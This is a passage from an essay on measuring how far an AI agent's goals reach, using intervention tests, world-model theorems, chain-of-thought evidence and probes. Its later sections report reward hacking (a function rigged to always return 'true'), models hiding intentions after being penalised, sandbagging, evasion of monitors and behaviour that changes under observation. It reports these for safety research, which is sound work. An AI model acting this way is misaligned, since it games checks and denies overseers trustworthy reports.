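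Gerd Sommerhoff tried to make this idea precise in *Analytical Biology* (1950). Roughly, behaviour is directed at an outcome if it would vary with the circumstances in the way needed to produce that outcome. Ernest Nagel distinguished two aspects of such behaviour. *Plasticity* is the ability to reach the same outcome by different routes or from different starting points, and *persistence* is the tendency to compensate for disturbances. (Abel and colleagues use "plasticity" differently, for a measure of the information flowing from observations to actions.) Nagel also required that the disturbance and the response be able to vary independently. This excludes the ball in the bowl, because the ball's position determines the force that returns it to the bottom.

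The biologist Daniel McShea also uses persistence and plasticity to identify goal-directed systems, but he attributes both to a larger structure that surrounds and guides the system, as a food gradient guides a bacterium. That structure may be larger than the system's goal. A gradient might extend a long way, but if the bacterium adapts only to the sugar around it, we have no evidence of a larger goal.

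We can test whether someone has a farther goal or only a nearer one by blocking the nearer one. If frost kills a gardener's seedlings and she buys half-grown plants from a nursery, she was probably after the tomatoes. We learn very little if she sows more seeds, because she might do that whether she wants tomatoes or just wants to raise seedlings.

Some AI experiments include obstacles too. *CoinRun* describes an agent that kept learning in new levels without receiving rewards there. It went back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck. Some versions of the tasks in *Instrumental Choices* block the honest ways of succeeding. An agent that breaks a rule only in those versions is probably doing so to complete its task, but this doesn't show why it wants to. *Instrumental Choices* also cautions that evidence about one task doesn't establish that agents with different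 final goals would behave the same way.

### A procedure for finding the scale of a goal

We can combine these tests into a procedure:

1. List the outcomes that the agent might be pursuing, from the nearest to the farthest, and note the extent of each.
2. Change one of them by guaranteeing it, making it worthless or altering what leads to it. Leave the agent's effects on all the nearer outcomes as they were, and make sure the agent can find out about the change.
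3. See whether its behaviour changes more than it does after a similar change that leaves this outcome alone.
4. Repeat this for the other outcomes, and record the farthest one at which the behaviour still adapts.
5. For each outcome that passed, remove its effects on everything farther away and test it again. If the agent still adapts, it wants that outcome for its own sake.

The gardener might respond like this:

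| Change | What watering can still achieve | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| A sprinkler keeps the seedlings healthy | Nothing | Stops watering |
| A blight will kill the plants in July | Healthy seedlings | Stops watering |
| The village soup kitchen, which takes half her crop, will close before August | Healthy seedlings and tomatoes | Waters half as many plants |
| A charity ends hunger in the next county | Everything it did before | Carries on as usual |

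We learn little from the sprinkler because every hypothesis predicts that she will stop. The blight shows that she wants more than healthy seedlings, and the soup kitchen shows that part of her goal is to feed people in the village in August. She keeps half the plants, so she presumably wants some tomatoes for another purpose. The charity provides no evidence of a wider goal, but we can't rule one out. She might care about hunger everywhere and think that her tomatoes could never reach the next county.

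The fifth step is necessary because the farthest outcome isn't always the agent's final goal. The machine that takes control of a million computers to do a sum would adapt to changes in computers all over the world, but it would stop if they were no use for the sum. The largest outcome that passes the third step but fails the fifth gives an agent's instrumental reach, and the largest that passes both gives its final reach.

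The volcano fails the test at the first change because nothing in it adapts to the climate. If another eruption had already cooled the planet, or if the sulphuric acid droplets somehow stopped blocking sunlight, the volcano would still erupt when the pressure overcame the rock.

A broadcast tower on its own doesn't adapt to changed circumstances. It transmits a flood warning even if everyone in range already knows about the flood. The station's editors might replace the warning with the evening concert in that case, and if a hill blocked the signal to one valley, they might telephone the people there. The goal of warning the whole region therefore belongs to the station as a whole, or to its editors.

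In the seaside house, when the coin always landed tails, we couldn't tell from the agent's behaviour whether it wanted to light the stairs or the lighthouse. To find out, we can disconnect the lighthouse from the switch and leave the lamp alone. An agent that only wants the stairs lit will carry on as before. If we then rewire the lamp so that it lights when the two switches are in the *same* position, that agent will start putting its switch down. The same changes would let us distinguish the goal of lighting the stairs from the more complicated goal of having the lighthouse shine after tails and go dark after heads, which fitted the agent's behaviour equally well when the coin was fair.

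### Why the tests can give wrong answers

An agent may adapt to a change only because it has learned a reaction to that kind of change. GPT-4 was presumably trained on a lot of text about emergencies, so it could have learned what people usually say once an ambulance is coming, without having the goal of getting anyone to hospital. The best safeguard is to try changes unlike anything the agent met in training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line placed at random in many mazes. It adapted well to each new maze, but when given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it usually went for the gem. Moving the line had shown that the agent was pursuing something, but couldn't reveal that it was pursuing a colour.

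A more theoretical objection is that the proof connecting Ward and colleagues' behavioural definition with their original one relies on an assumption that no real system is likely to meet. The proof assumes that the agent chooses the best policy after *every* intervention and passes over an alternative only for something strictly better. They argue that GPT-4 comes close enough for the definition to be useful, but accept that it is unclear how well language models fit the assumption. They also accept that the definition may attribute intentions to a very broad range of systems that change their behaviour.

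The test can go wrong in both directions when agents are imperfect. The gardener might forget to water because the neighbour who promised her the tomatoes stayed talking until dark. Or she might keep watering out of habit, even though she had been watering for the tomatoes. We can reduce these errors by repeating the test and comparing the results with visits in which the neighbour promises nothing.

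AI models may also recognise that they are being tested. *Instrumental Choices* notes that frontier models can reason about this and can behave differently when they do. A model that behaves well because it expects someone to read the results is adapting to the evaluator's verdict, a nearby outcome that we failed to hold fixed. Matched versions help if they all look equally like tests, because the verdict then matters about as much in each, but we still can't learn from them what the model would do if it were sure that nobody was watching.

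For goals on the scale of a planet, we can rarely change the outcome itself. We can't guarantee world peace, for example, to see whether the prisoner stops writing. We could build a simulation, but an agent that knew it was in one might have no reason to care what happened there. We could also change what the agent believes, perhaps by giving the prisoner a newspaper that announces peace. But if he stopped writing, we wouldn't know whether he wanted peace or just wanted to read good news. A better test would be to convince him that the newspapers will announce peace whatever happens. If he keeps writing, his goal extends beyond what the newspapers say.

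Finally, an agent that doesn't adapt may be ignorant rather than indifferent. Balleine and colleagues trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar water. They made half the rats ill immediately after a session with the sugar water and the other half six hours later, when the illness should not have put them off it. The next day, with no sugar water available, the rats that had been made ill immediately performed the second action less than the others did, but they performed the first action just as often. We might conclude that the first action had nothing to do with wanting sugar water.

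In a second experiment, Balleine and colleagues made all the rats ill immediately, then let half of them taste the sugar water again before the test. These rats performed the first action less than those that had tasted only water. Apparently, the rats had to discover that they now disliked the sugar water before they would stop working for it at a distance. The second action had declined without this experience, which the researchers attribute to a Pavlovian process, roughly an automatic response to signals of reward. The action that adapted sooner may therefore have been weaker evidence of a goal.

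*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we can usually assume an animal wants to eat, escape, fight or mate, but we are often unsure of both the goals and the beliefs of a language model. If a model doesn't react to a change in some distant outcome, it may not care about the outcome, may not have noticed the change, or may not believe that its actions make any difference.

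Ignorance doesn't always make the result wrong. If the chemist had never heard of the ozone layer, no change to it would have affected the choice of refrigerant, and we would be right to conclude that it lay outside the chemist's pursued reach. The rats, however, knew about the sugar water and were working for it, but hadn't found out that it had lost its value. Before we treat a failure to adapt as evidence of a narrow goal, we should check that the agent knew about our change and what it meant.

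## Evidence from what the agent knows, plans and says

What an agent knows can help us judge which goals it could pursue well. An agent with no idea how its actions affect world food prices is unlikely to be good at stabilising them. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a precise version of this in *General agents contain world models*.

The current state and the agent's action determine the probability of each possible next state, as in a Markov decision process. A *world model* is an estimate of those probabilities. The simplest goals are to reach one of a set of states now, at the next step or eventually. More complicated goals are sequences of these, and a goal's *depth* is the number of sub-goals in the sequence. A robot that has to clean the kitchen, then clean the living room, then return to its charger has a goal of depth 3. If a goal allows alternative sequences, its depth is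 the length of the longest one.

The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Richens and colleagues assume only that, for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could have. If the best possible chance is 80 per cent and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time. They prove that the agent's policy then determines a world model whose errors are limited:

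$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Here *P* is the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state, and *P̂* is the estimate we can recover from the policy.

### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

Suppose a robot pushes a door that sometimes sticks. We give it a goal that it can achieve either by having the door open at most *r* times in the next 100 pushes or by having it open more than *r* times. We design the goal so that the robot's actions show which option it is pursuing. When *r* is low, a good agent chooses "more than *r*", and as we raise *r* it switches to "at most *r*". If it switches at 70, we can tell without looking inside the robot that it is acting as if the door opens on about 70 per cent of pushes. An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, which makes the estimate less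 precise.

Suppose a transition happens half the time and δ is 0.1. If the agent is competent up to depth 51, the recovered probability is wrong by at most 0.105. If it is competent up to depth 5,001, the error is at most 0.0105. Even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate at that depth must have a model accurate to within 0.032.

The theorem guarantees less about what an agent knows of rare events. If a transition has a 1 in 500 chance of happening, the limit on the error at depth 51 is about 0.009, more than four times the probability itself. The theorem therefore doesn't require the agent to have learned that the event can happen at all.

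Agents that care only about the next step don't need a world model of this kind. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent always makes the best choice, we can't infer any limits on the probabilities from its policy. For example, an agent choosing between two doors into a room only needs to know which is more likely to open. It will make the same choice whether the doors open 90 and 10 per cent of the time or 51 and 49 per cent.

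They also tried a simplified version of the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's assumption didn't hold, but the average error in the recovered models was still low. This error fell as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals, at about the rate the theorem would suggest.

### Knowledge without pursuit

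Depth is the number of steps in a plan, not the distance or time it covers. A village society's goal that its church bell should ring one day has a depth of 1, even if that day is five centuries away, because an "eventually" sub-goal has no deadline. A child who has to place 51 jigsaw pieces in a fixed order has a goal of depth 51, even though the whole task takes place on one table. Success at deep goals shows that an agent knows its environment well, but the environment may be tiny.

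The theorem is more useful when we already know that the environment is large. An agent that can't predict how its actions affect the climate can't be reliably good at a wide range of multi-step goals about the climate. So if an agent lacks a usable model at some scale, that is evidence against its pursuing goals competently at that scale, though it may still pursue them ineffectively, as the prisoner does. The theorem applies only to agents that do well at many different goals, so an agent with only one goal may succeed by routine, as the thermostat does.

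The proof is also limited to environments that the agent observes completely, and no agent observes the whole climate. Agents can be much worse at using what they know when they see only part of their surroundings. Arghal and colleagues hid parts of a grid behind fog that cleared as a model moved. Even GPT-5.1-Thinking, a frontier model when they tested it, doubled back needlessly and headed for dead ends it had already seen.

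We can't make the reverse inference, from a wide world model to wide goals. A telescope archive may cover galaxies billions of light years away, but it has no goals. A language model may be able to explain grain markets on every continent when its only task is to correct spelling. Richens and colleagues point out that an accurate world model can be used to find a good policy for any well-defined objective. We therefore can't tell from the model which objective an agent has. The same model of the atmosphere would serve an agent that wanted to know when to bring in the laundry and one that wanted to cool or warm the planet.

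They compare their method with two older ones. Planning starts from a world model and a goal and produces a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a policy and a world model and infers the goal. Their method starts from a policy and its goals and recovers the world model. So to work out an agent's goal, we need to know how it behaves as well as what it knows.

We may learn a little more from what an agent gives up to acquire knowledge. If the prisoner traded his meals for foreign newspapers, we would have some reason to think he cared about foreign affairs, though he might only be curious.

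### Plans and stated reasons

The gardener's diary could settle whether she wants tomatoes or only healthy seedlings, which we can't tell from her watering. If she wrote in April that she was growing tomatoes for the soup kitchen, we would have evidence of the more distant goal before August.

A plan is better evidence that an agent is pursuing a distant outcome if that outcome changes what the agent plans to do. If a gardener's plan is "Water the seedlings to feed the village", it is weak evidence that she wants to feed the village, because anyone who liked seedlings would water them. "Sow a late variety, because the soup kitchen is busiest in September" is stronger evidence if she then sows one, because someone who only liked seedlings would have no reason to choose a late variety.

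Many AI models now write a *chain of thought*, in which they work through a problem before they answer or act. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) states that monitoring this text can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private* describes a model that had to program a complex test function. After realising that the tests checked only for successful completion, the model made the function always return "true". Its reasoning suggested that it was trying to pass the tests, a smaller goal than writing a function that worked, whereas the code alone might have suggested that it had misunderstood the task.

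In the Hugging Face investigation, METR also relied on transcripts to conclude that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer. Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked on the same investigation, wrote that a lack of reasoning transcripts would have greatly hampered it.

### Whether the written reasons are the real ones

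*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls a reasoning trace *faithful* when it reflects the intermediate information that the model relied on to reach its answer. It argues that researchers who use traces as evidence should test for faithfulness instead of assuming it. A faithful trace can still be mistaken, as when the gardener's sincere plan relies on a soup kitchen that closed last year.

Many reasoning traces omit something that determined the model's answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers put a hint in the prompt. The models frequently gave the answer the hint suggested without mentioning the hint in their reasoning. An unmentioned goal could presumably determine an action in the same way.

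Models also keep writing out reasoning after they have settled on an answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compares when a model's internal activity settles on an answer with when the answer appears in the text. Across nine models and seven sets of problems, the two often happened at different times, and usually the internal activity settled first. The models were fairly small, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the method detects when a model settles on an answer but not everything that led to it.

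Asking a model about its reasons afterwards may be less reliable than reading its trace. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) examines whether models acknowledge the influence of reasoning in their own traces, and its title indicates that they don't.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites work showing that reasoning tends to be faithful when a task is difficult enough that the model needs the reasoning to perform well. This could help us detect wide goals, because bringing about a distant outcome often takes a long chain of steps that would be hard to work out without writing them down. But earlier studies reviewed in *Lie to Me* (2026) suggest that faithfulness varies with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so we can't test a model once and trust its traces from then on.

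Models may also have less need to write down their reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better base-model training and some changes in architecture improve a model's ability to reason without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can make models better at controlling what they write. These abilities are imperfect proxies, but OpenAI concludes from them that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable.

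OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. It could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded monitors during sabotage tasks. These findings came largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, and Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall. However, Infobae quotes an evaluation in which Astra shortened its reasoning when testers merely told it that it was being monitored. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's report that a successor is even better at evading this monitoring in some tests.

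Penalising models for what they write can make their intentions harder to detect. The Decoder reports that when OpenAI researchers punished a model for "bad thoughts", it learned to conceal its intentions and kept exploiting shortcuts.

We can estimate how much this matters with some made-up numbers. Suppose we start with a 10 per cent chance that a system has a wide final goal, and that systems without such a goal still write about one in 2 per cent of cases, perhaps because they imitate their training text.

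| How often systems with a wide goal write about it | Chance of a wide goal if the system writes about one | Chance of a wide goal if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 4% |
| 10% | 36% | 9% |

A trace that mentions no wide goal is moderately reassuring in the first row, but we learn almost nothing from one in the second row, where systems usually leave their wide goals out.

### Finding and changing plans inside a network

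Since a model can leave its goal out of its reasoning, researchers have also looked for goals and plans in its internal activity. The usual tool is a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read particular information from that activity. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers then change the activity and see whether the behaviour changes too.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. The network was not given an explicit model of how the game works. The researchers used probes on its internal activations to predict, for each square, whether and from which direction the agent would next step onto it, and which way it would next push a box off it. These predictions often formed connected routes from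 boxes to targets. Probes given only the board did much worse, so the probes on the network weren't simply working out the solutions from the board.

Bush and colleagues then designed puzzles with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. They edited its internal activity to mark the squares on that route as ones it would never use, and to mark the first step of the long route as part of the plan. They tried this on 200 puzzles for the agent's own path and 200 for the path of a box, editing each of the network's three layers in turn:

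| What they edited | Agent took the long route after the edit | After a random edit of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| The path of a box | 56–81% | 4–32% |

This is good evidence that the network uses the plans that the probes detect. The results for random edits varied a lot, but the real edits did better in every layer. However, an edit counted as successful only if the agent went on to solve the puzzle, so the experiment changed how the agent got the boxes to their targets but did not change its final goal. The 200 puzzles of each kind were rotations and reflections of 25 designs. Bush and colleagues say it remains unknown whether agents in general can learn to plan.

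Similar edits have been less successful in a language model. Arghal and colleagues could read the approximate position of the goal square from GPT-OSS-20B's activity. Even on the largest grids, their estimate was off by less than two squares on average, and 82.5 per cent of the model's moves made sense on the map the researchers reconstructed. After the model had reasoned, they could read its next move correctly 66 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

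Arghal and colleagues then replaced some of the model's activity with activity from a similar grid where the goal or the agent was somewhere else. Doing this in one layer at a time didn't change the model's move in any of 456 attempts, but doing it in every layer at once always did. In a control where both grids called for the same move, the model made that move in all 144 attempts, so the procedure hadn't just broken the model. They suggest that the information is spread across many layers. But replacing all the activity about the grid is close to showing the model a different grid, so we learn little from the result about where or how the model represents its goal.

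Neither study shows how to measure the *scale* of a goal. To do that, we would need to find the agent's separate representations of a nearer and a farther outcome, change only the representation of the farther one, and see whether the agent acted differently. In the seaside house, for example, we could change the agent's representation of the lighthouse but not of the staircase lamp. The representation of a goal that extends over years or continents may be much harder to find than that of a square on a grid.

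### When the evidence conflicts

A stated reason is most useful when we can use it to design a test. *Position* (2026) describes a method for changing the factor identified as decisive in a model's reasoning and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as that reasoning implies. Similarly, if the gardener writes in her diary that she is growing half her tomatoes for the soup kitchen, we can see what she does when the kitchen announces that it will close.

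If she has read the announcement but still waters every plant as before, we should be less confident that she was growing them for the soup kitchen, however often she wrote in her diary that she was. She may have found another use for the tomatoes, but until we have checked whether she has, the diary is weak evidence.

Now suppose she waters only half the plants, although she never mentioned the soup kitchen in her diary. She left out one of her main reasons, so we should trust the diary less. We shouldn't infer that she doesn't care about hunger in the next county just because she never wrote about it. When an AI model's behavior conflicts with its traces in this way, we have a reason to discount every reassuring trace it has produced in similar situations.

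A stated goal can also conflict with what the agent knows. If the gardener writes that her tomatoes will end hunger in the next county but has no idea how they would get there, she may be sincere but ineffective, or she may be repeating a slogan. To help tell which, we could check whether she tries to find out about transport. Conflicts between a probe and behaviour are harder to interpret. If we can read a distant outcome from a network but changing the representation we found doesn't affect behaviour, we haven't shown that the network is pursuing that outcome. However, as the experiment with GPT-OSS-20B shows, we may just have changed too little of the representation.

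Different kinds of evidence may agree only because they have a common cause. For example, a model that recognises a test can adjust both its written reasoning and its actions.
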